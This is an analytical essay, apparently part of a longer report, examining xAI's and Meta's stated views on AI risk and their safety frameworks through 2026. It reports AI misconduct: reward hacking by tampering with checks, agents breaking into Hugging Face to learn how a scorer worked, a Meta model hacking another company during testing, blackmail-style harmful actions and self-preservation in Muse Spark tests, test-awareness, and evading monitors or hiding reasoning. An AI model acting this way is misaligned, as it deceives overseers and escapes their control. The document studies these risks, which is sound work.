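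It is especially hard to test whether an AI has truth as its goal, because truth is useful for almost any goal, and an AI that seems devoted to it may be using it to pursue something else. The online essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* observes that people mostly want truth because it helps them make useful predictions. Russell's coffee robot also needs to know where the coffee machine is and who is walking towards the off switch.

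Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth. They cite Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as an early failure of Musk's plan. They also think the plan would be lethal if it succeeded, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. This assumes the AI values truth above everything else and wants unlimited amounts of it. If the AI also had a modest concern for people, Musk's point that sparing them would take few resources would apply again.

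Patel asked Musk how xAI would stop an AI from cheating in training. Developers often reward a model when an automatic check finds that it has solved a problem, so a model can earn the reward by tampering with the check. Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier," since a badly designed rocket will blow up no matter what its designer claims.

That is a fair answer for rockets, but the test shows only whether the AI has understood physics. It cannot show whether the AI tells people the truth, let alone cares about them, since a swindler also needs accurate beliefs. Patel made the same point by citing physicists who made discoveries under Stalin and Hitler. Musk replied that such people were stuck in a system they did not necessarily believe in, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, who he said only wanted to go to the moon. But von Braun built the V-2 missile for the Nazis, so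 the example supports Patel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also support Patel's point, since they did it mainly to find out how a scorer worked.

Musk's most practical idea is a "debugger" that would let engineers look inside an AI, find where its thinking went wrong and trace the mistake to its source in training. He said xAI was working on one and praised Anthropic's work in this area. Such a tool could in principle show whether an AI valued truth for its own sake or only as a means to other goals. thezvi suspects that Musk also wants to train models against what the debugger finds, which could teach them to hide their bad reasoning from it. The idea also suggests that Musk is less fatalistic about controlling AI than he sounds, since engineers who can find and correct an AI's mistakes still have considerable control over it.

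Musk does not claim that his plan is certain to work; he told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. But *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* recommends training AI to follow orders instead, because its owner could then order it to be curious and, if it started dissecting people, order it to stop. Musk would presumably answer that no order could restrain a vastly superior mind for long. Even if he is right, obedience would give developers a chance to correct mistakes while the machines were still weak enough for orders to restrain them.

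### From the pause letter to "join the club"

Musk was warning about AI long before he founded xAI, and once said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon" (Pastis, 2023). In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause that would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He announced xAI less than four months later, on 12 July. Two days later he said, "If I could press pause on AI or advanced AI digital superintelligence, I would." He added that a pause did not seem realistic and that he had been somewhat reluctant to do anything in the field. In the same discussion he described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

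Signing the letter and founding the company are consistent, because a person can want everyone to pause and still decide to build if nobody does. Musk also kept giving warnings after founding it. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reports that in September 2023 he told American senators that AI could do great good but also destroy civilisation.

By July 2026 Musk was playing down the letter, telling The Economist that he had been "just one of many signatures on that thing". He said AI could still move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. The Economist wrote that his decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests".

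Musk's view of what would be lost if humanity died out may also have changed. When Patel described AI as the main risk Musk was worried about, Musk said he was not sure that it was, and that "the important thing is consciousness". He expects nearly all intelligence to be artificial eventually and thinks it good for intelligence to spread through the universe, ideally with humans included. He also called himself "very pro-human". But someone who thinks conscious machines could outlive humanity has less to fear from human extinction than someone who thinks everything valuable would end with it. The two could give the same probability of extinction and reach very different conclusions about building AI.

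Musk said he decided to take part because his attempts to restrain AI had failed. For a long time he declined to work on it. Then he helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had a near-monopoly. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader. He had not meant to accelerate AI, but "all roads lead to acceleration". He said he could either be sad about that or "join the club".

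### Do his reasons support building faster?

The story Musk tells about OpenAI is better evidence against founding another AI company than for it. If his last counterweight made the race faster, the next one may do the same. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p if xAI stays out. If it joins, it reaches superhuman AI first with probability s, and the risk is then q. If a rival gets there first, the risk is p + d, where d is the extra danger from rivals who hurry because of xAI. Joining makes the world safer only if

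s × (p − q) > (1 − s) × d.

Suppose p is 20 percent, xAI's approach would halve it to 10 percent, and xAI has a one in five chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, and the right side is 0.8 × d. Everyone would be safer without xAI if its presence adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk from its rivals. If truth-seeking AI is no safer than what the rivals build, any hurry xAI adds increases the risk.

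Musk could reply that leading a large AI company gives him influence he would otherwise lack. That is plausible, because rivals are more likely to listen to someone who could outcompete them. But his influence reduces the danger only if he uses it to slow them down or make them more careful.

Musk claims that nobody can stop AI, and it is true that no single company can. Each laboratory may gain by racing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Still, by late July 2026 there were signs that a collective slowdown was possible. Altman had paused OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face attack and said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including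 Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary. Rob Bensinger, whom thezvi quotes, argues that people can also press their governments for an international ban on superintelligent AI, though he admits that a ban will not happen by default.

Musk told The Economist that the American and Chinese governments have the power to limit the release of a dangerous model. If they do, AI's momentum is not quite as unstoppable as he said elsewhere in the interview. Governments still might not agree to a ban, and a ban might not hold.

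Musk also argued that people probably shouldn't press a stop button, because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. But the most likely outcome is a poor guide when extinction is also possible. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. He answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." This repeated his claim that nobody can stop AI, but didn't explain why people shouldn't stop it if they could. The abundance is uncertain too. Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim, who declined to put a figure on the risk of extinction, was equally sceptical of Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, according to Fortune (2026).

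Delaying AI might also delay cures for diseases. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from 15 to 14 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, that one-point reduction would save 82 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the wait would be worthwhile even if AI could have prevented all those deaths. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, and Musk, who wants to settle other planets, thinks about the distant future more than most people. Nobody knows whether a year would reduce the risk by that much, and it would do so only if developers spent the time on safety.

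Musk's fears therefore give him a reason to build more carefully, and to slow down whenever his rivals will. If people will one day lose control of AI for good, they have to get its values right before then, and more time would help. His beliefs support building faster only if xAI's values are better than its rivals' and its speed does not make those rivals hurry. He has offered little evidence that xAI's values are better, and his experience with OpenAI suggests that rivals would hurry.

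### What he wants rivals and governments to do

Musk has supported several measures that would restrain all AI developers at once. In August 2024 he called California's SB 1047 a tough call but said the state should probably pass it. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan for any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to keep the ability to shut the model down. These rules would have covered any xAI model that expensive, so they could have cost Musk money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

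In July 2026 Musk proposed that rival laboratories inspect each other's models. He had discussed the idea with Hassabis, who had just called for an American body through which the industry would test its own models. Under Musk's plan, the leading companies would hold a safety call every week or two, and each would give its competitors a week or two to test a powerful new model before release. The competitors would use the model over an internet connection, so the developer would not have to hand it over. If they found a danger that the developer did not address, they would alert the government, which could limit the release. He wanted Chinese companies to take part, with warnings going to both Washington and Beijing.

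Musk thinks that competitors understand the technology better than officials do and have a strong incentive to "keep each other honest". As an example, he said that Amazon, rather than anyone in government, noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House. He also pointed to the American film industry, whose own association rates how suitable films are for children.

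Musk's plan for rival labs to review each other's frontier models would go beyond their current cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum but do not show each other unreleased models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). xAI is not a member of the forum, so Musk could have started by joining it.

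Competitors' incentives are less reliable than Musk suggests. A company might exaggerate a danger to delay a rival's product, or the companies might all be lenient in the hope of receiving the same treatment. Wrongly approving a dangerous model also does far more harm than misrating a film.

Timing is a more serious problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to stop them. OpenAI also missed the warning signs for weeks with full access to its own systems, so a rival testing over the internet for a week might miss them too. It would do better at measuring specific abilities, such as how well a model can break into computers, which would have been useful with Mythos. Musk recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. According to TRT Haber, when he repeated the proposal after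 Coxon's resignation, he wanted it in place as soon as possible and warned that the risk would grow unless companies took more precautions.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of the most powerful AI. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on speed, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Musk posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported, but the post did not commit xAI to anything. His post fits his signature on the 2023 letter better than it fits his remark about the stop button two months earlier, although slowing down is not the same as stopping.

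## What Meta has done about AI safety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and can overrule anyone at the company on AI, as Musk can at xAI. LeCun had no such power, so his near-zero estimate is a guide to Meta's conduct only if the people who made the decisions shared it. The best evidence of what they believed is the safety rules they wrote and the models they released.

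### LeCun's authority

LeCun led AI research at Meta. Researchers at its FAIR lab built the first Llama language model in early 2023, but a product group called GenAI built the later versions. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that Meta prioritized GenAI's products over research and that former employees described FAIR as "dying a slow death".

LeCun also had no visible role in Meta's safety rules. Under the framework that Meta published in February 2025, "a leadership team" approves each release. Meta did not name the team's members or give its chief AI scientist a task in the process. LeCun may have influenced colleagues informally, but the rules did not require anyone to consult him.

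In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, for more than $14 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta and now drives its AI decisions, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Three months earlier Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that treats losing control of AI as a national security threat. After he joined Meta, LeCun, who called that danger ridiculous, worked for him.

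### The February 2025 framework

Meta (2025) published its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in France, the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Meta started from catastrophes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to "threat scenarios", the steps someone might take to cause each one. It promised to test whether its models could help with those steps.

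The framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The cyber catastrophes it considered were an automated break-in at a large, well-defended company, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and scams large enough to do widespread economic damage. The chemical and biological catastrophes ranged from unskilled people making known weapons to skilled groups inventing new ones.

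Meta sorted models into three levels:

- A *moderate* model gives no significant help with any threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
- A *high* model gives significant help but does not make a scenario possible. The rule was "Do not release", and only a core research team could have access until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.
- A *critical* model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk for the planned release. The rule was "Stop development".

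A promise to stop development is about as strong as a safety promise gets, but Meta defined the critical level so narrowly that a model might never reach it. To be critical, a model must uniquely enable a scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta finishes a model that could guide a small group through making a chemical weapon, and a rival's model could do so equally well. Meta's model is not critical, because the group could use the rival's instead. If the rival used the same rule, its model would not be critical either, and neither company would have to stop.

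Meta could also lower a model's risk rating after finding that the model enabled a catastrophic scenario. The company would first pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials. If it found one, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the rating could then drop to high. This is reasonable when the barrier is real, since someone who knows how to make a weapon may still be unable to make it. But Meta would decide whether the barrier was real, and it would have an interest in releasing the model.

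*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Meta's cyber thresholds as very high and its planned safeguards as unpromising. Meta admitted that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to set definitive numerical limits, so senior staff would judge each case.

Meta's threat scenarios did not include loss of control. Meta defined a threat scenario as a way in which "different threat actors" might cause a catastrophe, so every scenario had a human cause. It mentioned deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks".

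This list of dangers fits LeCun's estimate closely. He and Zador had written in 2019 that people would use AI as a weapon but that AI would not try to take over. Someone who believed that would list hacking and poisoning as dangers, but not AI disobeying people. The framework doesn't show that Meta thought every AI catastrophe nearly impossible, because a company that thought so would have had no reason to plan for biological weapons.

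### "Stop" becomes "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, a little over three months after LeCun left. The new framework is longer and in several ways stricter, but it no longer includes the promise to stop.

| Subject | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyber; chemical and biological | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control |
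| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to surpass Meta's existing models in a risk area, among others, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute to" one? |
| High level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
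| Who approves a release | "a leadership team" | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The change is clearest in the introduction. In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In 2026 it kept the sentence but deleted the words "stop development and". For critical models, the table now prescribes "Develop with Mitigations", so on a literal reading Meta will continue developing a model with mitigations even if it cannot reduce the risk.

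In a later, firmer passage, Meta promises to continue developing a critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". If it can't do that, it still has to stop, as it did under the old promise, which also applied only when mitigation had failed.

The practical difference is whether Meta commits to pausing development while nobody knows if the safeguards will work. In 2025 it said it would pause during its investigation and, if it found no further barrier, would not resume until it had adequate safeguards. The new text contains no explicit pause. The table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which outsiders cannot check without knowing what levels Meta accepts.

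The rules on access also became vaguer. The old framework limited access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", but Meta now promises only to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls". In both versions, Meta promises to protect a critical model from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It doesn't qualify its promise this way for models at the high risk level, so the guarantee is weaker for the more dangerous critical models.

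The change at the high level is mainly one of emphasis. Both the old label, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations", mean that Meta will not release a model until safeguards work.

Other changes make the framework stricter. Its threshold went from whether a model could "uniquely enable" an attack to whether it could "substantially contribute to" one, which many more models can do. Meta also can no longer excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's is equally dangerous. Both versions cover only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools. In 2025 those tools could include other companies' AI, so the list of dangers might have shrunk as AI improved. In 2026 Meta specified that the comparison is with a world without general-purpose AI.

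The new definition of a covered model closes a similar gap. Under the old wording, a company that had fallen behind its competitors could have argued that none of its models counted as frontier AI.

Meta recorded the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" in a log at the end of the framework. But Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the 8 April post that introduced the framework, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and does not mention the dropped promise.

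The weaker promise is at least as likely to mean that Meta had become more worried as that it had become less worried. A company that puts the risk near zero can readily promise to stop, because it doesn't expect to have to. The promise is harder to make once the company thinks it might have to keep it. By April 2026 Meta had a model that it rated high before safeguards, one level below critical.

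### Loss of control enters the framework

In 2026 Meta defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that power. It did not try to list the disasters that might follow, but assumed in a footnote that if an AI system stopped working as intended in this situation, "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize".

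Neither LeCun nor Musk has ever conceded anything like that. Musk expects people to lose control and probably to live in abundance afterwards. Meta's assumption is a cautious starting point for safety tests, not a forecast, since the company did not say how likely loss of control is.

The framework concentrates on keeping control of a model by testing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. Testing could fail if AI speeds up its own development so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can examine them, or if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitor or learns what the monitor misses.

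Meta tests for these dangers in two stages. It first runs fairly simple checks, such as whether the model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task much worse. A model that passes any of these checks goes on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or identify the monitoring system and get past it unnoticed. If the model could substantially contribute to a loss of control, Meta analyses it further and rates it high or critical.

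The section is weakest on containment. Meta recognises that an AI might steal a copy of itself or acquire money and computing power "as an instrumental means to accomplish their objectives more effectively". This is instrumental convergence, which LeCun had told Bengio was relevant only in a fantasy world. But Meta lists these dangers as "emerging", which means that they do not count towards a model's rating because Meta considers the available tests too immature. It also lists as "emerging" the gradual loss of human oversight as people come to depend on AI and forget how to do the work themselves.

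The new section does not fit well with a near-zero estimate of the chance of AI takeover. Someone sure that machines would never resist people would have little reason to test whether AI models sabotage monitors. LeCun could answer that these tests are the ordinary engineering he recommends, and that his estimate is low because he expects companies to run them. That answer is consistent, but his low estimate would then depend on work that Meta had not promised to do while he was there.

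His departure may have had little to do with the change. According to Longterm Wiki, the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index found that Meta and other major developers had no testable plan for keeping control of highly capable AI. California's SB 53, a milder successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. Meta's new framework has provisions on all of this. Competition, criticism, legislation and Wang's arrival could each explain the new section even if Zuckerberg's view of the risk has not changed.

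### From Llama to Muse

For years Meta was the largest American company to let others modify its most advanced models. It released Llama's weights for free, an approach that Fortune (2025) described as different from that of many rivals. In the 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly and argued, much as LeCun did, that outside researchers could then assess them independently.

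Meta's release of model weights doesn't show that it thinks the danger is low. Weights can't be recalled once released, so a company that saw little danger would be more willing to release them. But Meta could have thought that future AI was very dangerous and still considered Llama 4, the last generation, safe to release because it was well behind the best closed models. Meta also had a commercial reason to release weights, since free models weaken competitors that charge for theirs.

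On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open-source models.

Keeping Muse Spark's weights closed makes sense given the dangers Meta found in the model. Meta concluded that without safeguards, Muse Spark might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The main safeguards are that the model refuses dangerous requests and Meta monitors users, but someone who had the weights could get around both. Meta assumed users would not have access to the weights, so it did not test how well the model would keep refusing after further training. Its conclusion that Muse Spark was safe to release therefore applies only to the closed version.

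Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the model private, having spent more than $14 billion on the Scale deal alone. Whether it acted for safety or for money, the decision shows that it no longer treated openness as a principle for every model. Meta could have acted for either reason without anyone there changing their mind about AI takeover.

### The Muse Spark reports

Since 2026 Meta has published much more about its tests. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which has more than 150 pages, is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's launch, though Meta had already described the main findings on launch day. Muse Spark was well above human experts in biological knowledge and in solving laboratory problems. Meta could not rule out that a version without safeguards would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the risk high before safeguards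 and "moderate or lower" after them.

In Meta's tests, Muse Spark, with the protections ordinary users get, refused or answered safely in 98 percent of cases on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. The framework gives 80 percent as an example of an acceptable result. When testers use a standard set of techniques for getting around refusals, the example is 40 percent, so a model could pass while failing on most of the questions. Meta says it may set stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

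GPT-5.4 scored 75 percent on the same questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59 percent. The comparison is biased in Meta's favor because Meta tested its own product with all its filters but tested its rivals' models through their APIs, which leave out any extra filters in the rivals' apps.

Muse Spark came closest to one of Meta's limits on a test called Agentic Misalignment. The test puts a model into fictional situations like the one in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail, and measures how often it takes a harmful action. Meta's framework allows a rate of at most 50 percent for models that can already do certain long or covert tasks. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0 percent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

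A limit of 50 percent is very lenient when two rivals score zero. Meta published the limit on the day it released a model that passed by 2.3 points. It may have chosen the limit without looking at the score, but outsiders can't tell. Meta acknowledged "self-preservation and resistance to discontinuation" in controlled tests and considered both acceptable. It pointed out that Muse Spark could not yet work as an independent agent in Meta's apps.

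Meta had better evidence that Muse Spark could not yet escape supervision. The model struggled to pursue a secret goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task. It was also too weak at independent research to make AI development outpace Meta's ability to test the results. Meta's "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control rests mostly on what the model could not do, so the company would have to justify the rating again for each more capable successor.

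Muse Spark's outputs also often included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, told Meta that this was the highest rate it had seen. In Meta's own work, the suspicion appeared in 19.8 percent of samples from public tests and 2 percent of samples from internal ones, possibly because the public tests were in the model's training data. Meta found that the suspicion affected behaviour in 3 of the 20 evaluations it examined, none of them about dangerous abilities.

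One of the dangers in the framework is a model that behaves differently in tests than in normal use. Meta admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could in principle make a misleading evaluation look credible throughout, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

For the next release, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, puts the rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment at 1.1 percent, down from 47.7. Over the same three months, the model's score on Google DeepMind's test of situational awareness (roughly, how well a model understands its own circumstances) rose from 29.3 to 55.1. Such results are hard to interpret, because the drop in harmful actions could mean that Meta had made the model much better behaved, that the model had become better at recognising a test, or some of both.

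Muse Spark 1.1 was much harder than the earlier version to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it reads. On AgentDojo, one test of this, attackers succeeded 0.7 percent of the time, down from nearly 12 percent. This part of the improvement is easier to trust because even if the model behaved well only because it was being tested, it would have had to spot the hidden instructions, which is most of the skill the test measures.

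The new version also did better on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where its success rate rose from 65.4 to 92.9 percent. Meta could no longer rule out a high level of cyber risk before safeguards. The model remained well behind its rivals on harder tasks, succeeding 0.8 percent of the time on ExploitGym, compared with 14.8 percent for GPT-5.5. Meta added safeguards, rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and let outside developers build their own agents on the model.

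Meta does not run every safety test for each release. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the tests the company thought most relevant to Muse Spark's "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents reason together at length. In April, Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts invent a new biological weapon, reasoning that people could use the model only through Meta's own products.

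This is more than one would expect from a company that considered AI catastrophe nearly impossible and could do as it liked, but the law and competition partly constrained Meta. The reports also fit a narrower version of LeCun's estimate, since the dangers that Meta rated high before safeguards come from people misusing AI, and it rated loss of control "moderate or lower" both times.

### The EU code, the chatbot rules and the hacking incident

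Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. He did not claim that the dangers were imaginary, so the refusal is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk. The code's safety chapter would have required Meta to assess loss of control, and nine months later the company added loss of control to its own framework. Meta seems to have objected less to assessing the danger than to having a regulator decide how to assess it.

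A month after the refusal, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them.

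Meta's chatbot rules are relevant to LeCun's argument that competent people will not leave out safeguards. Several departments at his own company had reviewed a written rule that most parents would have rejected immediately, and Meta withdrew it only after a journalist asked about it. The teams that judge whether a remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable also rely on internal review, and a journalist would find their mistakes harder to spot. The chatbot rules are not evidence of how likely anyone thinks an AI takeover is, since a person could think extinction impossible and still want to protect children.

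It was disclosed in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. This was a containment failure, the danger that Meta had listed in April as too poorly understood to count towards a model's rating. In July, Meta had given Muse Spark 1.1 a "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control. The hack does not strictly contradict that rating, because the rating depends on whether tests and monitors still work. But it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that Meta's models would stay inside their test environments.

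LeCun attributed the Hugging Face attack to engineers who built leaky sandboxes, and the same explanation may apply here. If it does, the incident is compatible with a low estimate of the probability of AI takeover, but harder to reconcile with confidence in Meta's engineers. They had the example of OpenAI's July failure by the time of the disclosure, though perhaps not when the test took place.

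### Zuckerberg's view

In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". He said Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He focused on the danger that a few organisations would control superintelligence and use it to replace people's work. As a remedy, he proposed "personal superintelligence", an AI for each person that helps with that person's goals.

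That is a different fear from extinction or machine takeover. It overlaps with LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling AI, although the remark about open source is more cautious than anything LeCun said in public. The letter contains no probability, and "novel safety concerns" could describe a risk of one in ten or one in a million.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote in a post that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. He said Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without first asking anyone else to do the same (quoted in ETV Bharat, *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026).

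The product Zuckerberg meant was probably not Muse Spark. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies the product as Meta's personal AI agent, though other reports call it a model. An agent that acts for people in their own accounts can do more damage than a chatbot, so delaying it would be sensible. Meta had also postponed an earlier model, code-named Avocado, which it had planned to release in March 2026, according to a New York Times report cited by MediaPost. Companies delay products for many reasons, and the only evidence that the Muse delay was for safety is Zuckerberg's own statement.

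If his account is accurate, the delay is the biggest sacrifice for safety described here, since several months is a long time in a race between AI companies. It would show that Meta takes seriously the harm an unsafe agent could do, but it would be only weak evidence that Meta is worried about AI takeover, because the risk of leaked messages or emptied bank accounts would be reason enough to wait.

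Zuckerberg gave two reasons to expect labs to be careful without a collective slowdown. He said that people will not want agents that disobey them, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm.

Customers punish faults they notice, but they care mostly about whether an agent serves them. The agent that best serves its owner may harm somebody else, for example by breaking into a company's computers to get a job done. Customers would also notice a fault too late if it appeared only when a system was powerful enough to resist correction.

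Liability has a limit too, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and one of its models has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, which is a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage to the world is

0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion,

but the expected loss to the company's owners is at most

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion.

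The owners bear a fiftieth of the risk they create, so they may gain from releasing a model that is clearly a bad bet for everyone else. Zuckerberg's incentives to prevent harm work best for harm that a company can survive and pay for, and extinction would leave nobody to sue.

He also wrote that Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas, which is less than Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Meta's reports do include tests by Apollo Research and the security company Gray Swan. He said that Meta had committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Outsiders cannot check how Meta divides its computing power, and a minority of it could still support a great deal of research.

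According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg agreed with the argument of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that market pressure would hold companies accountable. Huang also called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one, which is close to LeCun's position. Zuckerberg's opposition to a collective slowdown is consistent with a near-zero estimate of catastrophe, but also with a belief that the danger is real and that each company can handle its own share. Unlike LeCun, he did not ridicule the danger. He called alignment one of the most important capabilities that will set AI models apart, which suggests he considers it a real problem.

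## What xAI has done about AI safety

Nobody at xAI can overrule Musk, so he is responsible for its safety rules in a way that LeCun never was for Meta's. The company published its first rules in February 2025, almost two years after its founding, and has rewritten them three times since. The later versions cover more dangers, but the newest contains no number that an outsider could check.

### The February 2025 draft

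xAI dated its first framework 10 February 2025, the day the summit in France opened and the last day it could claim to have met its Seoul deadline. The document, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), was unfinished. In a copy dated 20 February, xAI said that the rules would apply to "future models not currently in development" and that it planned to release an update within three months. The update is dated 20 August, three months late.

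xAI released Grok 4 during the delay, and the draft did not cover it. In a data disclosure attached to a later framework, xAI says that it began training Grok 4 in about September 2024. The only model on its list with a later starting date is Grok 4.1, which began training in about May 2025. By the time xAI published that model's card in November, the new framework had replaced the draft. On these dates, the draft never applied to any model on the list.

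Most of the limits xAI proposed for Grok's test results were blanks, written as "X%" with an example beside them. xAI said it would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, the example was a maximum score of 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent and the best language models had reached 35.4 percent, so Grok would have had to refuse many of the questions or be much less capable in virology than rival models.

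To assess the risk of losing control of its AI, xAI proposed one test of lying and another of what a model values. Researchers can estimate a model's values by asking it to choose between many possible outcomes and looking for patterns in its choices. xAI wanted to know whether Grok would value gaining power, spreading AIs like itself or protecting its values from change. For coercive power, xAI's example limit was a correlation below zero between how strongly Grok prefers an outcome and how much of that power the outcome gives it, so Grok should generally prefer outcomes that give it less.

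Musk says that people's fate will depend on the values of an AI they cannot control. xAI's test of a model's values addressed that fear more directly than any test the company has named since. The test had an obvious weakness, because a model inclined to seek power could hide that tendency. xAI also admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". In August it dropped the test without replacing it, while still warning that AIs might develop values at odds with humanity's interests.

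### Two limits in the August 2025 framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contained two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI said that it planned to add more limits.

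How much protection the first limit gives depends on how often a user can try again. Suppose that Grok answers 4 percent of restricted questions, and that somebody needs the answers to five of them to make a weapon. With one attempt at each question, the chance of getting all five answers is

0.04⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

If the person rewords each question 100 times, and each rewording has a fresh 4 percent chance of working, the chance of getting all five is

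(1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.92.

In practice, a filter that recognises a topic will block most rewordings, so they are not independent attempts, and xAI uses such filters. The limit would still be more informative if xAI had said how many attempts a tester gets.

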